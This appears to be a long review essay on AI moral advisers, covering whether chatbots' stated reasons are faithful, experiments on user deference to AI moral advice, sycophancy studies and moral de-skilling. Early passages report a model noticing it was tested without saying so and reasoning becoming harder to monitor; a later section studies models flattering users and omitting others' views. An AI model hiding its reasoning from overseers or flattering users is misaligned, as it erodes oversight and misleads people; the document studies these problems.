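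Another method translates a model's internal state into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. A similar tool might reveal that a chatbot had registered which answer the doctor wanted. However, the method's training rewards a translation when a program can reconstruct the internal state from it, and doesn't directly reward faithfulness. The translations therefore need checking too, and the researchers used other methods to confirm their main findings.

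This work hasn't yet explained why models give the moral advice they do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that researchers can detect broad moral categories in a model's internal activity, though these representations can be brittle. To show that fairness decided a model's answer, researchers would have to alter the model's representation of fairness, not just detect it, and see whether the advice changed. Nobody seems to have done this for advice on a case like the transfusion.

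Written reasoning may be getting less complete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can resolve a moral dilemma without writing out its reasoning, any reasoning it does write may leave out the deciding factor.

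### When a good argument is enough

Many people would say that it doesn't matter whether a chatbot's stated reasons are its real ones if the argument is good. A judge rules on a lawyer's brief without asking whether the lawyer believes it, and a chatbot's argument could likewise justify its advice even if the chatbot arrived at that advice some other way.

The reply is right that a cause is not a justification, as Babic and colleagues' example of the blood donor showed. If a chatbot explained its advice by saying "I recommended this because you seemed to want it", that explanation could be faithful without justifying the advice.

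A good argument is enough when the doctor can assess it herself. If the argument rests on the claims that the patient is competent, knows she may die and is choosing freely, the doctor can check all three at the bedside.

How much a convincing argument should raise a user's confidence in a chatbot's advice depends on how well she can spot a bad argument. Suppose the advice is right in 80% of hard cases, and she finds the argument for it convincing 90% of the time when it is right. If she also finds the argument convincing 80% of the time when the advice is wrong, being convinced raises the chance that the advice is right only from 80% to about 82%. If wrong advice convinces her only 20% of the time, the chance rises to about 95%. A chatbot that can argue well for either side is more likely to convince users when its advice is wrong, especially if they know little about the subject.

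Even a careful reader can't assess facts that the argument leaves out. The doctor's notes might record that the patient's brother answered most of the questions about her faith. A chatbot could write a persuasive case for accepting the refusal in which every sentence is true but the brother is never mentioned. In court, the other side's lawyer would bring him up. Asking the chatbot to argue the opposite case may help the doctor, but the same model writes both arguments and could leave out the same fact twice.

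Sound arguments in individual cases can also hide an unfair pattern. Suppose a chatbot tends to recommend that doctors accept elderly patients' refusals of treatment but try again to persuade young patients. It could defend the first recommendation by appealing to autonomy and the second by pointing out how much the patient stands to lose. Each argument might satisfy the doctor, but neither would reveal that the advice depended on age. The patients would have reason to object even if nobody could find a flaw in either argument.

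Faithfulness matters most when people rely on the adviser again. If the doctor asks the chatbot about her next patient because its reasoning impressed her last time, she assumes the same reasons will guide its next answer. Anyone who expected GPT-5.2's principle about not taking active measures to guide its answer about the driverless car would have been wrong.

A hospital can test a chatbot's stated reasons before staff come to depend on it. It could take a set of cases, change a fact that shouldn't matter if those reasons are the real ones, and ask again in new conversations. It should run each version many times, because answers vary by chance. Suppose the chatbot recommends accepting a patient's refusal of treatment in 19 out of 20 runs when she is 70, but in only 8 out of 20 when she is 25 and equally competent. Her age is then affecting the advice, even if every explanation mentions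 only her autonomy.

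## How users respond to moral advice with and without reasons

The case for explainable advisers depends on people using reasons to tell good advice from bad. A doctor who reads an argument for accepting her patient's refusal of a blood transfusion, for example, is supposed to follow the advice if the argument holds up. If people do this, good reasons should make advice more persuasive and bad reasons should make it less so. Recent experiments clearly support only the prediction that bad reasons make advice less persuasive.

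### Pushing a stranger off a footbridge

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people this dilemma along with some advice. The advice was for or against pushing, came with or without an argument, and carried the name of either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. That makes eight versions. Among people who believed the advice came from ChatGPT, these shares approved of pushing:

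| ChatGPT's advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push | 27% | 23% |

When the advice came with an argument, approval was 43 percentage points higher after advice to push than after advice not to. Without an argument, the gap was 54 points. Advice may therefore have worked slightly better without an argument, but with about 160 people in each group, the 11-point difference could easily be due to chance. By the same calculation, arguments are unlikely to have widened the gap by more than about three points.

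People who thought the advice came from a human were also no more willing to accept it when it came with reasons, so the lack of interest in arguments is not specific to chatbots.

Krügel and colleagues think advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Both answers to the footbridge case feel terrible, and people can stop agonising once an adviser picks one. On their account, a bare "push him" does this as well as a reasoned argument. *Justification optional*, the version they published in 2026, presents this explanation more cautiously, as a suggestion. The caution seems right, because the result counts against the idea that arguments persuade people but doesn't show that relief does so.

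The experiment also had no group that received no advice, so nobody knows what the participants would have thought on their own. If half would have approved of pushing, the advice without reasons moved about a quarter of people in each direction. If only 30% would have, nearly all the influence came from the advice to push.

The dilemma is also artificial, and ChatGPT wrote the advice in December 2022. A current model would probably argue better, but that might not help much here. Anyone who has read the dilemma already knows that pushing the stranger would save five people and kill one, so they learn nothing new from an argument that five lives outweigh one.

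### Sensible reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In the last of three studies, 663 people in the UK marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. They then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI on other problems, read its advice to choose the selfish option, and answered again.

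The advice came in three versions. The first gave sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. The second gave no reasons and followed the recommendation with a neutral retelling of the dilemma, to keep the length about the same. The third gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated at the lower price, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the sale.

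The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it unless something is obviously wrong. They call this deference because the recommendation itself persuades people, and the argument only has to avoid raising suspicion.

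Sensible reasons may still have helped a little. Based on the reported averages, advice with sensible reasons moved people about 10 points, compared with 7 for advice without reasons, but the study was probably too small to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. The reasons were also easy to think of, since most people know that an extra $100 is useful. An explanation might help more if it pointed out something the user had missed, as the hospital ethicist's did for the nurses treating the 17-year-old with HIV.

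Compared with people who read no reasons, people who read the sensible reasons rated the justification as more convincing and said they had rethought their answers more, but both groups changed their answers by about the same amount. When a company asks users whether an explanation helped them, they may therefore say it did even if it made no difference to what they decided.

### Some moral arguments persuade more than others

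Reasons might matter more if they fit what people already believe. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, describes four studies. The first had a control group, which the footbridge experiment lacked. In it, 1,168 people, mostly students, faced nine dilemmas, and some received a few sentences of advice with each one. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but half of those who received it thought it came from a human expert. The advice randomly favoured either the utilitarian option, which produces the best overall outcome, or the deontological one, which follows a moral rule.

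Deontological advice from the AI raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75%, which for a typical participant and dilemma means an increase in probability from about 42% to 56%. The same advice supposedly from a human had almost the same effect. Utilitarian advice also came with reasons, but it had no measurable effect from either adviser. Wolff suggests that people readily accept advice that fits common moral norms and resist advice that goes against them.

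The labels fit some of the dilemmas poorly. Wolff dropped one because more than 90% of people gave the same answer, and two of the remaining eight were not moral questions (one was whether to take a train or a bus). The footbridge results are also hard to reconcile with the claim that utilitarian advice doesn't work, since at least 70% approved of pushing after ChatGPT recommended it. Unless most of them would have approved anyway, the advice persuaded many of them.

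The advice was much less influential in Wolff's study than in the footbridge experiment. Wolff's participants followed the AI's advice 55% of the time. Its direction was random, so they would have matched it about 50% of the time if they had ignored it. In the footbridge experiment, people matched ChatGPT's advice roughly 72% of the time when it came with an argument and 77% when it didn't. Wolff phrased the advice as cautious suggestions, which may explain part of the difference. The dilemmas and participants also differed, so no single figure describes how strongly AI advice influences people.

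In Wolff's second study, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's choices. In the third, people received advice from an AI and a human at once. When the two disagreed, people based their choices on what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for either adviser. In the fourth, people often changed a decision they had already made when the advice opposed it.

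Wolff also asked people how easy each choice was, which could have tested whether advice brings relief. But advice made the hardest dilemmas feel easier according to the dissertation's abstract for the first study, and harder according to the results section. The relief explanation therefore remains a plausible guess.

### How people can distrust an adviser and still follow it

People say they trust AI moral advisers less than human ones, according to four studies with 2,604 participants in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025). Participants trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, and they expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans. Even participants who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

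An explanation could make this distrust worse. If a chatbot explains that it recommends a sacrifice because five lives outweigh one, the user learns that it reasons in a way many people dislike. Everett says in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* that trust depends on both a system's accuracy and whether people are comfortable with its moral reasoning.

The lack of an explanation can also count against an adviser. People who tried Delphi, the model trained on crowd judgements, through a humanlike robot or a web page rated its moral competence highly. But its failure to justify its verdicts was a weakness, and people were hesitant about relying on such systems in future.

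Tone affects trust too. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people generally found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they thought better of one that sounded competent, particularly if it recommended a difficult trade-off.

This distrust doesn't seem to make people much less likely to follow the advice. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable (58 out of 100, against 51 for ChatGPT's), but both advisers influenced their answers about equally.

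The second study, with 490 participants, gave half of them much better grounds for distrust by having them use a version of AdviceAI instructed to give useless advice. When one participant asked what to do about lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated this version far below the good one. But when both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice about a new dilemma, the bad version changed people's answers as much as the good one did.

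Part of the explanation may be that even weak evidence can sway an undecided person. Suppose a doctor is evenly split between accepting her patient's refusal and trying again to persuade the patient, and thinks an ethicist is right 80% of the time and a chatbot 60%. She has reason to follow either, since she thinks both are right more often than not. If she had instead been 70% confident that she should try again, the ethicist's advice to accept the refusal should change her mind, while the same advice from the chatbot should only lower her confidence to about 61%. Distrust would therefore show up mainly in people who already had a firm opinion.

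That can't be the whole explanation, because Landes's participants answered on a sliding scale, where even an undecided person should shift their answer less for an adviser they trust less. People may also judge the advice itself and pay little attention to who gave it. Someone can think chatbots are generally unreliable and still find a particular suggestion reasonable.

People also fail to notice that advice has influenced them. bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement* summarises a 2023 experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl with 767 participants. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% said that the advice they read had not influenced them. But the answers they said they would have given without it still tended to agree with whichever advice they had read. Some of the 80% were surely right, but as a group they had adopted the adviser's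 view and thought it was their own. Telling people that advice comes from an AI won't protect them if they don't think it is affecting them.

Distrust may matter more before people ask for advice. People who dislike the idea of a machine giving moral guidance may never consult one, and Landes and colleagues expect that AI moral advisers could struggle to attract users for this reason. This would limit the influence of a product sold as a moral adviser more than that of a general chatbot, which people already have open when a moral question comes up.

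### Whether reasons protect people from bad advice

The absurd argument about squirrels stopped people from following AdviceAI's recommendation, but this doesn't show that reasons protect people. The recommendation to sell the laptop online was the same in all three versions, and the argument made it no better or worse. People treated a bad argument as evidence against the conclusion. If AdviceAI had recommended keeping the promise to the uncle and given equally silly reasons, the same reaction could have pushed them towards breaking it.

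Reasons therefore help people reject bad advice only if bad advice tends to come with bad reasons. Users will recognize nonsense, but a modern chatbot can usually give plausible reasons for poor advice, and a user who only checks whether the advice seems good enough is unlikely to notice that it is poor.

Buijsman reviewed experiments on topics other than moral advice and found mixed results, with the more encouraging ones involving explanations that made an answer easy to check. Wolff cites work in healthcare by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations improved non-experts' diagnoses. Such an explanation can direct someone to a spot on a scan that they can then examine. The reasons given for moral advice can sometimes be checked too. "Accept, because she has refused blood for years" gives the doctor something to look up in the notes, while "accept, because autonomy matters" does not.

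Checking advice also requires some desire to find mistakes, which people may lack when the advice suits them. Wolff describes experiments by Leib and colleagues in which an algorithm's encouragement to behave dishonestly increased cheating as much as the same advice from a person did, even when people knew its source. In 2022 research by Krügel and colleagues, people who made decisions together with an algorithm often failed to correct its unethical advice, and later used it to justify choices that benefited them. A more convincing explanation would only have given these people a better excuse.

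### When the chatbot takes the user's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually have an answer they would like to hear. AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they don't deserve it. In an example from The Decoder, someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home when there are no bins. GPT-4o answered that it wasn't wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up, and blamed the park for not providing bins.

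In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common such replies were by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from people whom Reddit users had voted to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the person was not at fault in 51% of the posts. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that, overall, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Newer models have since replaced some of these, so current figures may differ.

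The experiments on users are less likely to go out of date, because they test the effects of flattery, whichever model provides it. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where most Reddit users thought they were in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. All ratings used seven-point scales:

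| Effect of the sycophantic AI, in points | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people felt they were in the right | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew more about them than the chatbot did and had already formed a view. But half a point is still a noticeable change after one conversation. Controlling for personality and attitudes to AI made little difference, so Cheng and colleagues think anyone can be susceptible.

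People also rated the flattering version's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If companies train their models on this kind of feedback, the models may learn to flatter people more.

The experiments don't show that people were wrong about their own conflicts. Cheng and colleagues asked participants for conflicts that resembled ones where the crowd had blamed the user, but they chose ambiguous situations, and nobody heard the other person's side. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The study also measured what people said they were willing to do, and some who said they were willing to apologise may never have done so.

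Another difficulty is that the comparison chatbot told people they were in the wrong in the imagined conflicts, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presents several points of view and, in some studies, also with one that challenges the user. The research found that flattery affected how people experienced other people over time, as well as how they saw a single quarrel.

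None of these experiments compared flattery with and without reasons, so they can't show whether reasons make flattery more persuasive. They do show why users can't rely on a chatbot's reasons to detect flattery. GPT-4o's reply about the rubbish gave a true and relevant reason, that people generally expect parks to have bins, but left out what the missing bins meant for visitors. In the experiments, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. A user can find every sentence of such a reply reasonable and still get a one-sided account.

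The doctor would be especially likely to miss such a gap if she found it painful to let her patient die and the chatbot gave her reasons to keep trying to persuade the patient. She would see little cause to doubt reasons for doing what she already wanted to do.

### What reasons do for users

In these experiments, reasons had a clearer effect on what people thought of the advice than on whether they followed it. Obviously nonsensical reasons put people off, but sensible ones had little or no more effect than a recommendation given without reasons. This weakens the case for relying on users to catch the adviser's mistakes by reading its explanations. It matters less for developers who use explanations to look for faults, or for patients who use them to contest a decision.

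Participants in the experiments also had little cause to examine the reasons they were given. Most judged invented cases and didn't have to live with the result or defend it to anyone. A doctor has to explain her decision to the patient's family, which might make her read an argument more carefully. But she might also defer more, since Landes and colleagues think people may be especially likely to defer in complicated medical cases. None of these studies tested clinicians at work, and none used a readable model like METHAD, whose reasons are the ones that produced its advice.

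The most important missing comparison is between sound reasons and plausible but mistaken ones. Researchers could use cases on which nearly all ethicists agree, have an adviser give the wrong answer in some of them, and give half of the participants a persuasive argument for the advice. They would need to record separately how often people followed right and wrong advice. For example, if doctors followed right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time without reasons, but 85% and 75% of the time with them, the reasons would have made the adviser more persuasive and made the doctors much worse at telling when it was wrong.

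## How relying on advisers could weaken moral judgement

Experiments on advice usually last a few minutes, but a doctor could consult a moral adviser for her whole career. To catch its mistakes, she has to be able to notice, weigh and settle moral questions herself. The worry about moral de-skilling is that this ability may fade if she rarely uses it.

### From factory work to moral skill

The term "de-skilling" comes from studies of factory work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman described how employers split skilled work into small tasks and built the craftsmen's knowledge into machines and management routines. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, explains that Braverman was mainly concerned with power. The total knowledge used in production kept growing, but managers and engineers now held it, and workers who had lost it were easy to replace.

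In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea of de-skilling to moral skills, with soldiers as her main example. She extended it beyond the military in a 2015 paper. She is less concerned with workers' bargaining power than with the skills themselves. Many people regret the loss of handicrafts even when machines make equally good products. Vallor thinks moral skills are worth far more, and that something valuable would be lost even if machines made better decisions than soldiers.

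Vallor uses "moral skill" to mean the practical know-how of seeing what a situation calls for and judging how to respond. An honest person, for example, knows that lying is wrong, but also whom to tell the truth, when, how, and how much of it. Learners start by copying someone who is already honest, and need a lot of practice before they see for themselves what honesty requires. According to Hovd, Vallor's 2015 paper lists what a learner needs: examples to follow, some motivation, enough mental and emotional resources, and enough chances to practise. Automation mainly threatens the chances to practise.

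Moral skill differs from virtue, because someone can know what honesty requires and still lie. But people who lack the skill will often do wrong even when they want to do right. A doctor who could no longer recognise what was morally wrong, for example, could harm her patients despite her good intentions.

Vallor's military example is about people who supervise automated weapons and can veto an attack. Some would have a fraction of a second to decide, and some might watch over dozens or hundreds of drones. Even with more time, Vallor argues, people are qualified to overrule a decision only if they have made many similar ones, learned from their mistakes and been corrected by more experienced people. She doubts that textbooks or simulators can replace this experience. The first supervisors of a new system may have learned their judgement before it arrived, but their successors won't have.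 Similarly, a doctor who trained without an AI adviser might supervise one well, but the junior doctors she teaches might never learn to.

Vallor doesn't think de-skilling is inevitable. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them more demanding work, so she treats each technology's effect as an empirical question, since it depends on how people use the technology. AI could even improve moral skill, for instance by pointing out morally important facts that a soldier has missed. But in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) she warns that automation may not keep opening up new areas for human expertise, as it eventually did in the past.

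### Lost practice and missing reasons

*Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research plan from Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University, describes two ways in which automation could weaken moral judgement. One is Vallor's argument that if people develop judgement only through experience, a system that makes their decisions deprives them of that experience.

The other argument is that people tend to defer to automated systems, which often give verdicts without reasons. People who get used to such verdicts may stop connecting moral conclusions with the reasons for them. For example, if a high court handed its cases to an AI that announced only who won, lawyers would study how to predict its rulings instead of thinking about what justifies a ruling. They would still work on cases every day, but their legal reasoning would get worse because they would be practising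 prediction.

The risk of weaker moral judgement is a reason to want explainable advisers even if explanations don't improve accuracy. A doctor who uses a black box might learn that it usually returns "accept" for calm adults without learning why calmness or age should matter. If she could read MedEthEx's rule, she would see that the output depends on how autonomous the patient's decision is. But she would still get less practice at weighing autonomy against a patient's life, because the rule does that for her.

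Advisers also differ in which part of moral judgement they take over. MedEthEx and METHAD mostly take over the weighing of moral considerations, but the doctor still has to assess the patient because she must grade the patient's autonomy or capacity. A chatbot that reads her notes and identifies the issues they raise also does some of the work of noticing those issues. It may give better advice than either program but leave her with less to practise.

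### Skill that people need only when the system fails

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". One of them, as Humanising Machine Intelligence summarises it, is that the better an automated system is, the less practice its human operators get, but the more skill they need when it fails. A good system handles the routine cases, so the ones it gets wrong tend to be difficult. People usually become good at difficult cases by working through many simple ones, which the system now does for them.

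Suppose an adviser is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and a doctor whose judgement is well practised catches 80% of its mistakes. Two patients in 100 then get the wrong decision. A newer version is wrong in only 5 cases per 100, so she follows it almost automatically, falls out of practice and catches only half of its mistakes. Now 2.5 patients in 100 get the wrong decision. If the new version were wrong in only 3 cases per 100, the figure would be 1.5, and patients would be better off than they were with the original adviser. Bainbridge's irony is therefore a real risk, but a large enough improvement in the adviser can outweigh the doctor's loss of skill.

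Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, suggests dividing the work as airlines do. Pilots leave the uneventful parts of a flight to the autopilot and keep control of take-off and landing, which require the most skill. He says most people can run much of morality on autopilot, since they find it easy not to steal or attack anyone. But they need their own judgement for the difficult parts.

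Pilots who leave the easy parts of a flight to an autopilot still practise the difficult parts, because every flight has a take-off and a landing. A doctor might face a really difficult refusal of treatment only a few times a year, so if an AI adviser handled all the easy ones, she would have few cases left to learn from. People who consult chatbots probably ask about the cases they find hard, so they keep practising on easy cases and hand over the ones that would develop their judgement.

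Humanising Machine Intelligence adds that people would need moral skill even if automated systems never failed by today's standards, because moral norms change. AI systems learn from past data, so they tend to reproduce past values. In the mid-twentieth century, many doctors routinely hid cancer diagnoses from their patients. An adviser trained on those doctors' opinions would have recommended the same practice, and only people who could judge it for themselves would have seen a reason to change it.

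### A toy model of practice and decay

A simple model makes the argument about practice more precise. Let s be a person's moral skill, from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of cases they decide unaided. Practice closes part of the gap between their present skill and perfect skill, at a learning rate a. They also forget part of what they know, at a decay rate d. Each month, their skill changes by:

a × p × (1 − s) − d × s

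Skill stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

steady skill = ap / (ap + d)

With the invented values a = 0.2 and d = 0.05, the results are:

| Share of cases decided unaided | Steady skill |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.29 |

In the model, asking for advice on half of all cases lowers skill by only 0.13, but raising that share to 90% lowers it by another 0.38. If the model is roughly right, advice does little harm when people ask for it occasionally and a great deal when they rely on it for nearly every case.

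The decline is also gradual, so no single month would feel like a turning point. If a doctor suddenly goes from deciding every case herself to deciding a quarter of them, her skill falls from 0.80 to 0.66 after six months and 0.58 after a year. If she goes back to deciding every case, she recovers faster than she declined, from 0.50 to 0.75 in six months.

The model assumes that moral judgement is one skill, that people learn the same amount from every case they decide unaided and nothing from cases where they get advice, and that they get no practice anywhere else. It also assumes that people improve with practice, which is less certain in ethics than in most fields because people often don't find out whether they decided correctly. Each of the main objections to the de-skilling argument is that one of these assumptions is false.

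### Whether moral judgement is a practised skill

People may be able to learn moral judgement by reading and thinking, in which case losing practice would matter much less. Humanising Machine Intelligence holds that acting well clearly takes practical experience, but concedes that people could dispute whether judging well does. It expects to argue that judging well does take experience, because people have to be sensitive to the morally important features of a situation. Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, traces the comparison between moral knowledge and practical expertise to ancient Greek philosophy. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, however, questions whether "de-skilling" is the right concept for thinking about autonomous weapons.

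Both sides may be right about different parts of moral judgement. A doctor can learn from a book that relatives sometimes put pressure on patients, and that a refusal made under pressure should count for less. Recognising that pressure is harder to learn from a book, because it may show only in how the patient glances at her brother before she answers. The argument from lost practice is therefore stronger for noticing such details than for weighing principles, which people can also practise in a seminar or an argument with a friend.

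Hovd accepts that moral skills take practice but denies that soldiers have to get that practice in war. Vallor's examples of military virtue include Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who came upon the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968 and landed between the American troops and the fleeing villagers to stop the killing. Hovd points out that Thompson's character had sources outside war. He grew up in a family that valued discipline and rejected the racism around them in Georgia, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Few soldiers see enough combat to form moral habits from it alone, so they must bring most of their moral skill with them.

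Hovd's point about everyday practice is a good reply to the claim that one automated workplace would ruin people's judgement. The toy model can represent it by adding some practice from outside work. If that practice is worth 0.1 a month, half as much as deciding every case at work, steady skill falls only from 0.86 to 0.75 when the doctor goes from deciding all her cases to a quarter of them. But the reply works better for a hospital program than for a general chatbot. Someone who also asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with their sister, or whether to report a colleague, gives up some of the everyday practice that Hovd relies on.

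Hovd also thinks that institutions matter more than individuals. He sees little ethical problem in moral knowledge moving from people's intuitions into an organisation's rules and technology, as long as the organisation keeps it. A hospital could, for example, require staff to speak to every patient alone before accepting a refusal of treatment. This would protect patients from domineering relatives even if no doctor noticed one. Still, somebody has to recognise when the rule doesn't fit, such as when a patient sincerely wants her brother beside her when she decides.

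### Whether advice has ever done this before

People have long asked priests, parents and friends for moral advice. Green notes that laws, governments and culture already spare people much of the moral thinking they would have to do under anarchy. Vallor herself recalls that in the 1920s people worried the telephone would leave everyone isolated and unable to deal with each other. She also grants that AI isn't the only threat to moral skill, since an army could discourage moral reasoning using only templates and decision trees.

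Advice clearly doesn't destroy judgement in general, but the amount people can now get, and how little effort it takes, may be new. An ethics consultation takes hours to arrange, and a friend who gets a call about every small dilemma will eventually lose patience. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between AI systems and mentors. When a student keeps asking for solutions, a good mentor eventually stops to talk about what it takes to learn, but current AI systems answer immediately and almost never refuse. In the model, a busy friend can only slightly lower the share of cases people decide unaided, while a chatbot could lower it almost to zero.

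Relying on AI advisers probably hasn't weakened most people's moral judgement. Only a small share of the conversations in Anthropic's sample were requests for personal guidance, and people make many moral decisions every day without asking anyone. In the model, someone who decides 95% of cases unaided would have a steady skill of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for someone who never asks. The worry is more serious for the minority who consult a chatbot about most of their personal problems, and for workplaces that make consulting one a routine step.

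People may also learn from good advice, as Sliwa argued about learning to recognise sexism. If the doctor decides a quarter of her cases unaided, and learns half as much from a case with advice as from one she decides alone, her steady skill is 0.71, compared with 0.50 if she learns nothing from cases with advice. If she learns one and a half times as much from a case with advice, her skill rises to 0.85, which is higher than it would be without the adviser.

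Whether an AI adviser weakens people's moral judgement may depend less on how often they use it than on what they learn from it. A doctor probably learns very little from a verdict given without reasons, but she could learn a lot from a reason she can apply to her next patient. She has to think about the reason, though, and experiments on advice suggest that people often take the recommendation and pay little attention to the argument.

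### What researchers have found about moral skill

Very little research directly tests whether relying on advisers weakens moral judgement. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, collected 937 papers, of which 584 reported empirical research. Only 21 of those were about recent AI tools. They found mostly conceptual papers and narrative reviews on moral de-skilling, along with a few systematic reviews and one quasi-experimental classroom study, which reported a modest effect.

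The review deliberately included only work on harm, so it can't show whether digital technology does people more harm than good. It also didn't assess the quality of individual studies. But because the review was looking for harm, it is more notable that it found hardly any evidence of harm to moral skill. There seems to be so little evidence because almost nobody has studied the question.

The closest experiment to test moral judgement itself measured people's opinions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements. Their ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the shift was larger two weeks later. The participants didn't realise that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Discussions with a second chatbot without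 those instructions didn't change their ratings.

This shows that a short conversation can have a lasting influence, at least in a small group, but it doesn't show a loss of skill. Someone could become stricter about lying after a conversation and still be just as good at spotting lies and weighing excuses. No published experiment seems to have measured how well people judge new cases after using a moral adviser for a while and then losing access to it. The best available evidence comes from studies of other skills.

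### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor can find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

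The 19 doctors were highly experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Their detection rate without AI seems to have dropped by nearly as much as AI usually raises it, which is about eight points according to an analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite.

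The study has important weaknesses. All four clinics introduced AI, so there was no comparison group of doctors working without it, and anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before and slightly more cancers (eight, up from six), so the missed growths may mostly have been less dangerous. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Venet Osmani, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

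The speed of the change is also puzzling, since doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. They may instead have got used to the AI's marks on the screen and searched less carefully on days without them. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, mention a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was on, which would fit this explanation.

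Pedersen and colleagues ran a larger study in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after it was taken away. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

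AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. This counts against lasting de-skilling, but the study could have missed a moderate effect. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the one in Poland. AI also made no clear difference to these doctors while they had it. They may hardly have relied on it, in which case they had little reason to lose skill.

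The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, moral advisers could still cause it, because a doctor who consults a chatbot about some patients and not others keeps switching, as the Polish doctors did.

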